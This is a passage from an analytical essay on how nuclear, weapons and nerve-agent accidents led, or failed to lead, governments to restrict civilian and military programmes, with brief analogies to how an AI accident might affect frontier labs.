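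More cancellations followed. In Lithuania, opposition to a third reactor at Ignalina, already 60% complete, grew into a movement for national independence. Work stopped on three plants in the Volga region in 1990. Armenia's plant closed in 1989, after an earthquake had killed tens of thousands of people nearby. The Ukrainian parliament declared a moratorium on new reactors in 1990. Money was also running out, so no one can say exactly how many of these projects would have survived in a healthier economy. Before the accident the Soviet Union had 40 reactors running, 22 under construction and 65 more planned, by Nuclear Engineering International's count. Some of the 22 started up, but the government dropped its plans for expansion.

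The Soviet Union therefore both tightened state control of its nuclear programme and cut the programme back, but for different reasons. The central government tightened control because it wanted the programme to continue. Residents, scientists and nationalists in the republics forced the cutbacks, which they could do only because the government had become less willing to silence them.

Many of these restrictions did not last. After independence, most Lithuanians wanted to keep the Ignalina plant, and it closed only because the European Union made closure a condition of membership. Armenia reopened one reactor after several years of severe power shortages. Ukraine lifted its moratorium in 1993 and gets more than half of its electricity from reactors, according to the Kennan Institute. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Russia completed four reactors at Volgodonsk, one of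 the stalled sites, between 2001 and 2018, and it is now building 20 around the world, according to Fortune (2026).

Local opposition could still win occasionally. The Russian nuclear ministry revived a plant at Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, that it had halted after Chernobyl. About half a million residents voted on the plant in December 1996 and rejected it. The Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN VOTERS NIX POWER PLANT* (1996) notes that every candidate for governor had promised to respect the result.

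Outside inspectors found military sites much harder to enter. Russia's new nuclear regulator began with authority over both civilian and military installations. The armed forces resisted, and in October 1994 the government ended the regulator's authority over military sites and left the ministries to check themselves.

### Measuring the effect across countries

Each country had its own politics and economy, so it is hard to tell from any single case how much the accident mattered. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure its effect across all the countries.

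*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) measures how quickly the number of operating reactors grew before and after Chernobyl in each of the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear power station. It groups the countries by how democratic they were in 1985. The figures below are the change in yearly growth after Chernobyl, in reactors per country.

| | Simple before-and-after comparison | Adjusting for income per person | Adjusting for each country's own trend |
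|---|---|---|---|
| **All 34 countries** | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| **15 democracies** | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| **19 other countries** | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

After either adjustment, growth fell three to four times as much in the democracies as in other countries. Makarin and colleagues suspect this is because voters and lobbyists have more ways to stop a reactor in a democracy. But the democracies also had many more reactors. In 1985 they had 294 of the world's 363, or about 20 each, while the other countries had fewer than four each. Relative to the number of reactors they had, the adjusted fall is about 5 or 6% a year in the democracies and about 8% elsewhere. On this rough calculation, democracies didn't react more strongly, and growth fell further there because they had more reactors.

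The Chernobyl accident in 1986 could delay or stop construction of a half-built plant, but it could not explain the collapse in American orders a decade earlier. Makarin and colleagues say that the American fleet "fully stopped growing" after Chernobyl, but by their own count it had 90 reactors in 1985, and 112 had full-power licences by 1990. The price of oil also collapsed in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the accident from the effects of cheaper oil and the earlier fall in orders.

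The second half of the study is more persuasive because it looks at how the accident might have changed votes. Makarin and colleagues matched fossil fuel companies' donations to members of the US Congress with more than 37,000 of their votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members became less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money, but only after Chernobyl, and mainly on bills where the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely than their colleagues to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

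Companies may have donated more to politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, the pattern makes sense, because fossil fuel companies had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s and the accident seems to have made their arguments easier to act on. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, also found that the slowdown in democracies was larger in countries with large fossil fuel reserves. This could reflect stronger lobbies, or just that those countries had an alternative to nuclear power.

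*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) avoids the timing problem by counting construction starts, which change much faster than the number of operating reactors. It covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and concludes that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, while Three Mile Island did not.

The 2013 working paper sets out the method in full. Csereklyei first estimated how long each accident had affected each country. For each country, a computer tested all 30,504 combinations of possible durations for three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a small one at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969) and chose the combination that fitted best. Csereklyei then used these durations in a single analysis of all the countries, controlling for energy consumption and for how much each country had started building the year before. The coefficient for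 Three Mile Island was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for Chernobyl was −0.82.

Taken literally, the second number, −0.82, means that Chernobyl reduced the capacity countries started by about 56%, or that starts would have more than doubled without the accident. Csereklyei reads it as meaning that countries would have started 82% more capacity, but a coefficient this large on a logarithm can't be read directly as a percentage. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because most countries started no reactors in most years, and the study had to add one megawatt to every year's figure so that it could take logarithms. The study also chose the best-fitting durations and then tested them on the same data, which tends to make the effect look stronger than it was.

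The study's results for France and Italy have little to do with what the two governments decided. Chernobyl's estimated effect on construction starts is most negative in France, which kept its reactors and finished more, and almost zero in Italy, which closed all of its reactors. Csereklyei recognises that France may have stopped starting reactors because it had enough of them. The effect in Italy is probably small because the country had few construction starts to lose and the study doesn't count closures.

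Two of the findings fit the history better. The first is that countries that had recently been building reactors tended to keep building them, whatever else happened. The second is that the effect of Chernobyl lasted longer in some countries than in others. It had worn off by 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, but was still present in Germany and Belgium when the data ended in 2009. Distance from Chernobyl did not explain the difference.

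### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan set off a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The plant lost the electricity it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The badly contaminated area was about 600 square kilometres, compared with 13,000 at Chernobyl.

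Among large economies outside Japan, Germany reacted most strongly to Fukushima, some 9,000 kilometres away. Months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors, delaying the phase-out agreed in 2000. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. On 27 March, Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and the Greens took the premiership. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

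Germany's reactors were no more dangerous after Fukushima than before, but the accident ended the government's attempt to undo a nuclear phase-out that already had a law, a party and most of the public behind it. Germany also had plenty of coal and a growing supply of wind and solar power, so it could do without the roughly 18% of its electricity that came from reactors. When Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months, then closed them in April 2023. None has reopened. Ursula von der Leyen, who sat in Merkel's cabinet in 2011 and now heads the European Commission, has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune.

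Before Fukushima, Japan's 54 reactors produced nearly 30% of its electricity. By May 2012 all of them were off, although parliament never passed a law to close them. Japanese reactors have to stop about every thirteen months for inspection, and by custom a utility asks the prefecture's governor to agree before restarting one. After the accident governors would not agree, so the reactors went off one by one as their inspections came due. Suffolk County's refusal had stopped the Shoreham plant in a similar way, but in Japan local refusals stopped reactors across the whole country. Two reactors ran for about a year from July 2012, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

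Japan also replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012, and the following summer it issued much tougher standards on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. Every reactor had to meet them before restarting, and utilities decided to scrap many older reactors instead. Courts sometimes ordered reactors to stop even after the new regulator had approved them. The government also took control of TEPCO, the company that owned the Fukushima plant.

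Most Japanese wanted less nuclear power, yet in December 2012 they elected the Liberal Democrats, the party most in favour of it, because they were more concerned about other issues, chiefly the economy. The new government reversed Japan's rejection of nuclear power and supported restarts, since replacing the reactors with imported gas was expensive. But it kept the regulator's stricter standards, so restarts have been slow. In January 2026 a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa became the fifteenth to restart, and TEPCO's first. Fifteen years after the accident, most of the old fleet is still idle or has closed permanently.

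China quickly paused reactor approvals, but only briefly. On 16 March 2011 the government stopped approving new reactors and ordered safety checks at plants that were running or under construction. Building continued at most sites that already had permission. Approvals resumed in October 2012, with higher safety standards and, for the time being, only on the coast. China had about a dozen reactors in 2011. It now has 61, with nearly 40 under construction, and aims to overtake the United States. The only lasting restriction is that the government has not yet let companies build inland.

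### Who could afford to stop

The most obvious difference between these countries is how much it would have cost them to give up nuclear power. Italy hardly used it, and Germany had coal. France had little coal or gas and depended on its reactors for most of its electricity. Sweden promised to close its reactors, then found that it couldn't do without them. But cost does not explain everything, because Italy and Japan imported most of their fuel and still turned their reactors off. Cost may better predict how long a restriction lasts than whether a government imposes one. Japan, Armenia and Ukraine all restarted or resumed their nuclear programmes when the alternative became too expensive or left people cold.

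The public was afraid in nearly all of these countries, so fear can't explain why they reacted differently. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, according to figures quoted by Makarin and colleagues. Fear mattered most where people had a way to block nuclear power, through a referendum in Italy, a state election in Germany or a governor's consent in Japan. The Chinese government faced no comparable check. Soviet citizens gained ways to block nuclear power only after the accident, which is why the CIA's forecast was wrong.

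Organised opposition also takes time to build. West Germans had been occupying reactor sites since the mid-1970s, and the Greens had seats in the federal parliament three years before Chernobyl. In Taiwan the nuclear programme grew under authoritarian rule, and opposing it became part of opposing the regime. *When Power Becomes a Liability* (Lovering) describes how the Democratic Progressive Party adopted the cause, came to power in 2016 and closed the last reactor in 2025. By spring 2026 Taiwan was already considering reopening one (GZERO Media, 2026). In both places an accident strengthened people who had argued for restriction for years and had a party to vote for.

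An AI accident would likewise reach many governments at once, and most of them have no frontier lab. Those governments could restrict a foreign company's models without closing an industry of their own, much as Italy could give up reactors that supplied a twentieth of its power. Restriction would become harder every year as more of their businesses came to rely on the models. The United States and China look more like France in 1986, with a large investment and a strategic reason to protect it. Neither has a party in its national legislature that was founded largely to stop AI, as the German Greens were to stop nuclear power.

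France also shows the limits of that comparison, because its government never had to deal with a Chernobyl on French soil. The Soviet government had at least as strong a strategic reason to continue with nuclear power, since it wanted to save its oil and gas for other uses, but after Chernobyl it lost control of the decision for several years.

China's nuclear pause was easier to reverse than Germany's phase-out would be. China still had its construction crews and half-built reactors, and it resumed building within two years. In Germany the owners are dismantling the plants, so a return to nuclear power would mean starting from scratch. A pause in training AI models would probably be more like China's, since the chips and most of the researchers would still be there when it ended.

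## Accidents in military programmes

A company that sells electricity from a reactor has to satisfy a regulator, and often a court or a county as well. Military reactors, laboratories, submarines and bombers mostly faced no such outside checks. They also had serious accidents, some far more harmful than Three Mile Island. Most of these programmes continued afterwards, with stricter rules about who could handle dangerous materials and equipment, and how. Governments did give up some activities after a nuclear test in 1954 and a nerve gas trial in 1968, but it is unclear how much the accidents influenced those decisions.

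### Windscale, 1957

Britain made the plutonium for its first bombs in two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. The graphite inside a pile slowly stored energy, which the operators released from time to time by heating the core. On 10 October 1957 they found that one of these releases had set a pile on fire. They had heated the core a second time. According to Sun's account of the inquiry, the man responsible told the board they had done this several times before "with no serious ill effects".

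The Windscale fire released roughly a thousand times as much radioactive iodine as the Three Mile Island accident later did. Officials destroyed the milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that owned the piles, felt obliged to pay farmers for the milk (Batten, 2011). Nobody ordered a mass evacuation. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* gives a statistical estimate of at least 100 deaths, since doctors cannot tell which cancers the fire caused.

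Countryfile's report that the government suppressed news of the fire is too strong. People could hardly miss the farmers pouring away their milk, and the press covered what it called a "mishap", but the government did withhold the full explanation. Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's atomic weapons research, spent nine days at Windscale with a committee that interviewed 37 people, and reported on 26 October. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had just come home from Washington with a promise of renewed nuclear cooperation. He worried that a frank account of bad management would give the US Congress a reason to refuse to share its secrets. So he published a White Paper with a "less technical version" of the findings. The public could not read Penney's own text, the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, until January 1988.

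Macmillan presented the White Paper to the House of Commons on 8 November. The questions recorded in Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, were gentle. The leader of the opposition asked only whether later reports would be published. Alfred Robens, another opposition member, wanted reassurance that the power stations Britain hoped to export were safe, and Macmillan replied that a military installation of this type had "no connection whatever" with them. Harold Davies asked for an independent committee of scientists to investigate any future accident. Macmillan said one difficulty was that the real experts all worked, in one way or another, under the Authority. The Royal Air Force dropped Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb off Christmas Island in the Pacific that same day.

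The Authority never restarted either pile. It already had newer reactors at neighbouring Calder Hall that could make plutonium, so the closure had little effect on the weapons programme. The civil programme also "continued apace", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*. The same history credits the fire with hastening the creation of a nuclear inspectorate, which officials had already proposed, and with the founding of a national radiation protection board. The second claim seems overstated, as the board did not exist until 1970.

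Parliament passed a licensing law for nuclear sites in 1959. The consolidated version, the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, begins by forbidding any "person other than the Authority" to run a reactor on an unlicensed site. The Authority, which had just had the accident, therefore did not need a licence. The factory at Aldermaston that made the warheads stayed outside the licensing system until 1997.

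### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. Mayak did not appear on maps, so the accident was named after the nearest town, Kyshtym. The wind carried about 2 million curies of radioactivity over a strip of farms and forest about 300 kilometres long. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 villagers out, mostly without telling them why. No one has a reliable count of the deaths.

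The CIA heard of an accident within a few years but said nothing in public. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, apparently thinking that Western experts already knew. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Soviet officials confirmed it only in 1989. After the accident, engineers at the plant improved the cooling and monitoring of the tanks. The government closed the most contaminated land to farming and later declared part of it a nature reserve. Mayak went on making plutonium for bombs for another three decades.

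In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the large Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), drifted over its southern suburbs and quickly killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, blamed an air filter that one shift had removed and the next did not know was missing. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The government had an unusually strong reason to lie because the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

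The meat explanation held for years, and Matthew Meselson, an American biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, at first found it plausible. In the early 1990s his team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. By then the accident had led the Soviet government to move its anthrax production to a much larger plant it built at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

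### The *Thresher*, 1963

The loss of the USS *Thresher* is good evidence that military programmes can also survive accidents they do not hide. On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine sank during a deep dive off New England with all 129 people aboard. The Navy announced the loss within a day. The court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in water, which short-circuited equipment and led the reactor to shut down. In the court's view, the crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise.

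Within two months the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a certification system that covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. The builder must keep physical proof, such as test results and records of the metal used, that each of these parts meets its specification. A submarine without the certificate may not dive to its full depth. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not gone through the full certification.

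The Navy bought, operated and now inspected the submarines, so it was regulating itself with no outside regulator, and this worked. The number of submarines also kept rising, and the Navy finished its fleet of 41 Polaris missile submarines by 1967. Congress held hearings on the *Thresher*, but members mostly asked about pipe joints and shipyards, and few people asked whether the country should have nuclear submarines at all. It probably mattered that everyone who died had been on board and that there was no fallout for farmers or foreign governments to complain about.

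### The bombers

From 1958 the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise Soviet attack couldn't destroy the whole force on the ground. Up to a dozen were sometimes flying at once, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*. The bombs had also become riskier. In earlier designs, crews carried the capsule of plutonium or uranium separately and inserted it only before use. The new "sealed-pit" weapons had the material built in and surrounded by high explosive, which made them ready for immediate use but meant that a crash could scatter plutonium over the countryside.

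In 1959 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". They also warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke a public reaction "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

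In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A single switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding, according to Sandia reports released by the National Security Archive (2022). The Air Force strengthened the wings of its B-52s and continued to fly them on patrol with nuclear bombs.

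On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven airmen died. Three of its four bombs fell on land, and the explosive in two of them went off and spread plutonium over the fields. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, where more than 30 ships searched for it for 80 days. American crews shipped 1,400 tons of soil and plants back to the United States. On 21 January 1968 the crew of another B-52 put extra seat cushions too close to a heat outlet. The cabin filled with smoke, they bailed out, and the plane crashed on sea ice near the American base at Thule in Greenland. One man died and all four bombs broke apart. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), named after the bombers' operation, recounts a clean-up that filled 600 containers with debris and dirty ice.

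Nobody could hide these crashes, but the US government tried to say little about them. Air Force press officers in Spain referred to "the thing that is not a bomb", according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). After the Greenland crash, officials denied that the bomber had been on a routine flight to the area. In fact, four to eight bombs had been over Greenland continuously for almost ten years, despite Denmark's policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory. Nukestrat, a website on nuclear forces, calls the denial a lie and traces more than 30 years of Danish rumours to it.

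The day after the Thule crash, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, ordered the nuclear weapons off every aircraft on airborne alert patrol, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. But the command's own history, Strategic Air Command (1991), concluded that the Palomares and Thule accidents contributed but "alone were insufficient" to end the patrols. Flying had also become too expensive, the military needed the planes for the Vietnam War, and missiles in underground silos could now survive a surprise attack and strike back. The command had reasons to play down its accidents, but the timing supports its account. It had already cut the patrols to four aircraft before Palomares, and it continued them afterwards.

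Unredacted adds that senior Pentagon officials had been trying to close the programme for years and that Thule "finally gave them that opportunity". This seems the most convincing account. The patrols were no longer strategically necessary, and the accident determined when they ended. The arsenal hardly changed. In 1968 the command still had to keep about 40% of its bombers and nearly all its missiles ready to launch, and its bombers remained on ground alert until 1991.

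Foreign governments won more restrictions after the crashes than American critics did. Spain refused to let planes carrying nuclear weapons fly over its territory again, and Denmark insisted that the United States consult it before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there. Both governments had something close to a power to refuse permission, which no one in the United States had.

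Coded locks spread through the arsenal in the same decade, but the crashes were not a major reason. Sandia recommended the locks in October 1961, along with a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon, because so many bombs were by then in allied countries, where a rogue officer or a foreign army might seize one. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The locks prevented unauthorised use but gave no protection if a bomb fell out of a burning plane.

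The crashes led to a safety review, which set a target for the whole arsenal of at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion. Laboratories developed explosives that are harder to set off by accident. But by the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers had concluded that several older weapons, still on alert, might not be safe in a fire or a crash. In 1974 they asked the government to modify or retire seven types, and got "mostly delaying actions". They then took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings, which infuriated some defence officials. One of the weapons at issue in these years, a short-range missile carried by B-52s, stayed in use until 1990. That year a senator took an interest, laboratory directors testified and the *Washington Post* published the story. The defence secretary then banned crews from loading the missile in peacetime.

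### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under a wing. Everyone involved thought the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Nobody checked, because each person assumed that someone else had, as the political scientist Scott Sagan explained in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. For more than a day the plane sat on runways without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody was harmed, but if the plane had got into trouble in the air, the pilots would not have known what they were carrying.

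Someone told the press within a week. In June 2008 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, removed both the civilian and the military head of the Air Force. By then a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan had also come to light, and Gates had other disagreements with the two men. In August 2009 the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command, which largely recreated the Strategic Air Command it had abolished in 1992.

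The near miss at the Davis-Besse power station in 1977 led to almost no response, but after the Minot incident, in which six nuclear warheads were mislaid, the two most senior people in the Air Force lost their jobs. Armed forces may react more strongly than companies to a lapse in custody, even a harmless one, because losing track of a weapon is the failure they most want to avoid. The changes that followed Minot were all meant to tighten control of the weapons, and no one in the government suggested that the incident was a reason to own fewer.

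### Castle Bravo and the test ban

The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not react. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout landed on inhabited islands, and the Americans did not evacuate the 236 islanders until two or three days later. Many of them developed burns. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died in September.

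American officials might have kept quiet about the islanders' exposure to fallout, but the fishing boat returned to Japan, where newspapers reported the story by the middle of March and people stopped buying tuna. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. The United States extended the danger zone around its test site and finished the series, setting off five more bombs by the middle of May.

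The campaign that Bravo had started led nine years later to a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with the largest series of explosions yet. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both leaders. Negotiators spent much of these years on inspections, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. After the crisis, Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic earthquake stations but refused to go further, according to an official history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections. The two sides eventually left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the kinds that each could detect from a distance.

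The causes of the treaty can be roughly separated. Fear of fallout, which Bravo did more than any other event to create, explains why people wanted to stop tests in the air in particular, but not why the treaty was signed in 1963. The missile crisis seems more important to the timing, along with the discovery that weapons designers could do most of their work underground. The treaty gave the public what it had asked for, but the weapons programmes lost little, and the United States has carried out more nuclear tests since signing it than before.

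### Dugway and the end of American biological weapons

On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, over Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test site in Utah. One of the plane's tanks did not empty properly, and some of the agent escaped as the plane climbed away. The next day sheep began to die in Skull Valley, nearly 30 miles away, and ranchers eventually lost about 6,000. The Army first said it had done no such tests, but about a week later a senator's office released a Pentagon document showing that it had. The Army paid the ranchers without accepting responsibility.

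The sheep deaths alone might not have changed much. But in February 1969 a television documentary about them caught the attention of Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, who then discovered that the Army planned to send 27,000 tons of old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. In July a leak at an American base on Okinawa injured two dozen people. In November Congress restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical weapons. The Army stopped open-air tests of nerve agents, and the United States made no new chemical weapons until 1987.

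This is the best counter-example in the record. Accidents that people had seen led directly to a real restriction on a military programme in the middle of the Cold War.

President Nixon's weapons decision of 25 November 1969 is weaker evidence of the accident's influence than it looks. He renounced biological weapons altogether, including for retaliation, but promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and he kept about 30,000 tons of them. A chemical weapon had killed the sheep, so if the accident had been driving the decision, he would be expected to give up chemical weapons and keep biological ones.

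The reasons came from a policy review that the new government had begun in the spring. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and might infect the side that uses them. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack of any kind. Biological weapons are also cheap, so American research was mostly helping poorer countries learn how to make them. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the programme, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. The outcry over Dugway seems to have brought the subject to the president's attention and made the announcement popular, but the government chose what to give up according to military usefulness.

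The United States was willing to give up biological weapons before its rival, the Soviet Union, because it thought they were not worth having. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme, and an accident in that programme later killed people in Sverdlovsk.

### Why the programmes survived

Most of these organisations could decide how much to tell the public, and they generally told it late. Secrecy kept victims from knowing they had been harmed. It also limited debate to a small group, nearly all of whom believed in the programme. But the loss of the *Thresher* and the Palomares accident were front-page news, and the submarine and bomb programmes survived, so something besides secrecy must also have protected them.

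Nobody could stop a military programme by withholding a licence. In the United States, engineers at Sandia could only warn the Pentagon about unsafe weapons, which they did for 16 years, whereas a county on Long Island could stop a finished nuclear power station. The finances also differed. An electricity company with a half-built reactor had to borrow at very high interest rates to pay for new safety rules, and its customers did not need the power. The Navy's only customer was the government, which badly wanted submarines and paid for SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme. Such a buyer hardly ever stops a programme because of the expense of new safety rules.

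Having a rival abroad made it look dangerous to stop a military programme, but it could also make a joint agreement attractive, as in 1963, when the two sides exchanged promises. Without such a promise, a government tended to give up only what it could replace, such as armed patrols once it had missiles in silos.

Officials also tended to blame individuals. In September 1980 a repairman dropped part of a wrench down a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It pierced a fuel tank, and hours later the missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards. David Livingston, an airman who had gone back in to look for the leak, died. The Air Force claimed that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan that set off the fuel, but a surviving colleague strongly disputed this. The secretary of the Air Force called the missile "perfectly safe" and added that "accidents happen".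 Macmillan's White Paper had likewise emphasised staff mistakes at Windscale. An organisation that blames a person or a procedure can replace that person or procedure and keep the weapon.

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argued that this kind of blame misses the cause. He tested two theories of dangerous technology against declassified American records. The first is that a well-designed organisation with backups and a strong safety culture can avoid serious accidents. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is no time to intervene. According to Robertson's review of the book, the main tests were the Cuban missile crisis, the missile warning system and the Thule crash. The near misses that Sagan uncovered fit Perrow's theory better.

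An accident in a military programme can look like an attack, as the arrangements at Thule show. The radar station there watched for Soviet missiles. As a safety measure, the Air Force kept a B-52 circling above it day and night so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. If the bomber had crashed on the station and a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in a Soviet attack. In 1959 the Sandia engineers had imagined a similar case, in which commanders mistook an accident for the start of a war.

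Political leaders also told the military to be able to attack at any moment and never to have a serious accident. Sagan calls the conflict between these demands the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he borrows from Peter Feaver. The failures, Sagan wrote, "were not the product of incompetent organizations". That is fair to many of the crews but too lenient on their superiors. The officials who delayed acting on Sandia's warnings had a list of weapons and could have taken them off the planes, so they did not face an impossible dilemma.

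In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan argued that the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newer nuclear states, which had very few weapons, kept weapon parts away from missiles and planes, and put civilian bodies in control of the warheads. He also warned that helping the newer states make their weapons safer could backfire if it persuaded them that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

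A frontier lab has few of these protections today. Its customers would notice a serious failure, competitors would talk about it, and anyone harmed could sue. If a government moved the lab's best model into a classified programme, the model would gain most of these protections: secrecy, a single buyer that badly wants the product, and no outside body that could refuse permission. The next accident would be much less likely to lead to restriction, because fewer people would hear of it.

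### The accidents that stayed secret

All of this evidence comes from accidents that somebody eventually revealed. The Pentagon's public list includes 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. In *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of the subject, Blair (2014) cites a document showing that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. Blair also notes that a full record is still secret. Most of these incidents were probably minor. Other nuclear states have published much less.

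Even the official accounts leave things out. Strategic Air Command's 1991 history states that its alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares in 1966, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts three earlier crashes on the airborne patrols, including Goldsboro. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2014), by a historian of nuclear weapons, observes that alarmist accounts tend to exaggerate the chance of a nuclear explosion and official ones to dismiss it, and that people with full access to the records sometimes disagree.

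Military accidents probably lead to restriction less often than the known cases suggest. When an accident forces a government to give something up, people notice the change and ask about it, so the accident is harder to keep secret than one that changes nothing.

| Accident | When the public learned the main facts | What the government stopped doing |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 19 years later | Nothing |
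| Windscale, 1957 | The fire at once, the inquiry's report after 30 years | Running the two piles |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The crash at once, the near-explosion much later | Nothing |
| *Thresher*, 1963 | Within a day | Nothing |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 13 years later | Making anthrax in that city |
| Minot, 2007 | Within a week | Nothing |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Within weeks | Testing in the air, nine years later |
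| Palomares and Thule, 1966 and 1968 | Within days, though not in full | Flying armed bombers on alert |
| Dugway, 1968 | Within weeks | Spraying nerve agents in the open |

Governments gave up a whole activity only after Bravo, the two bomber crashes and Dugway. Each time, the public found out quickly, and the accident had harmed or alarmed people outside the armed forces (fishermen, Spanish villagers, the Danish government and ranchers). Publicity alone did not have this effect. The *Thresher* and Minot accidents also became public, but the first killed sailors and the second hurt no one, and neither led a government to give up the activity. Nine rows are too few to prove anything, and the military could replace or do without each activity that was given up. The pattern is still relevant to AI, because an accident like the ambulance failure would happen in public and affect outsiders.

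The record also has no accidents of the most serious kind. No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, so nobody knows whether the Sandia engineers were right in 1959 to think that such an accident would bring disastrous restrictions.

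## When governments took over private operators after a failure

Frontier labs are private, unlike the military programmes, so the closer precedents are private businesses whose work a government took over after a disaster. This happened to airport screening in the United States in 2001, to the owner of Britain's railway tracks soon afterwards, and to the Japanese electricity company TEPCO in 2012. All three governments wanted the service to continue. In Britain and Japan, the companies were also running out of money.

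### Airport screening after September 11

The hijackings of 11 September 2001 were an attack rather than an accident, but they drew attention to passenger screening, which private companies had done badly for years. The US government had required airlines to screen passengers since the early 1970s and treated security as a cost of running an airline. Most airlines hired security firms to do it, often the lowest bidder, according to PBS (2001).

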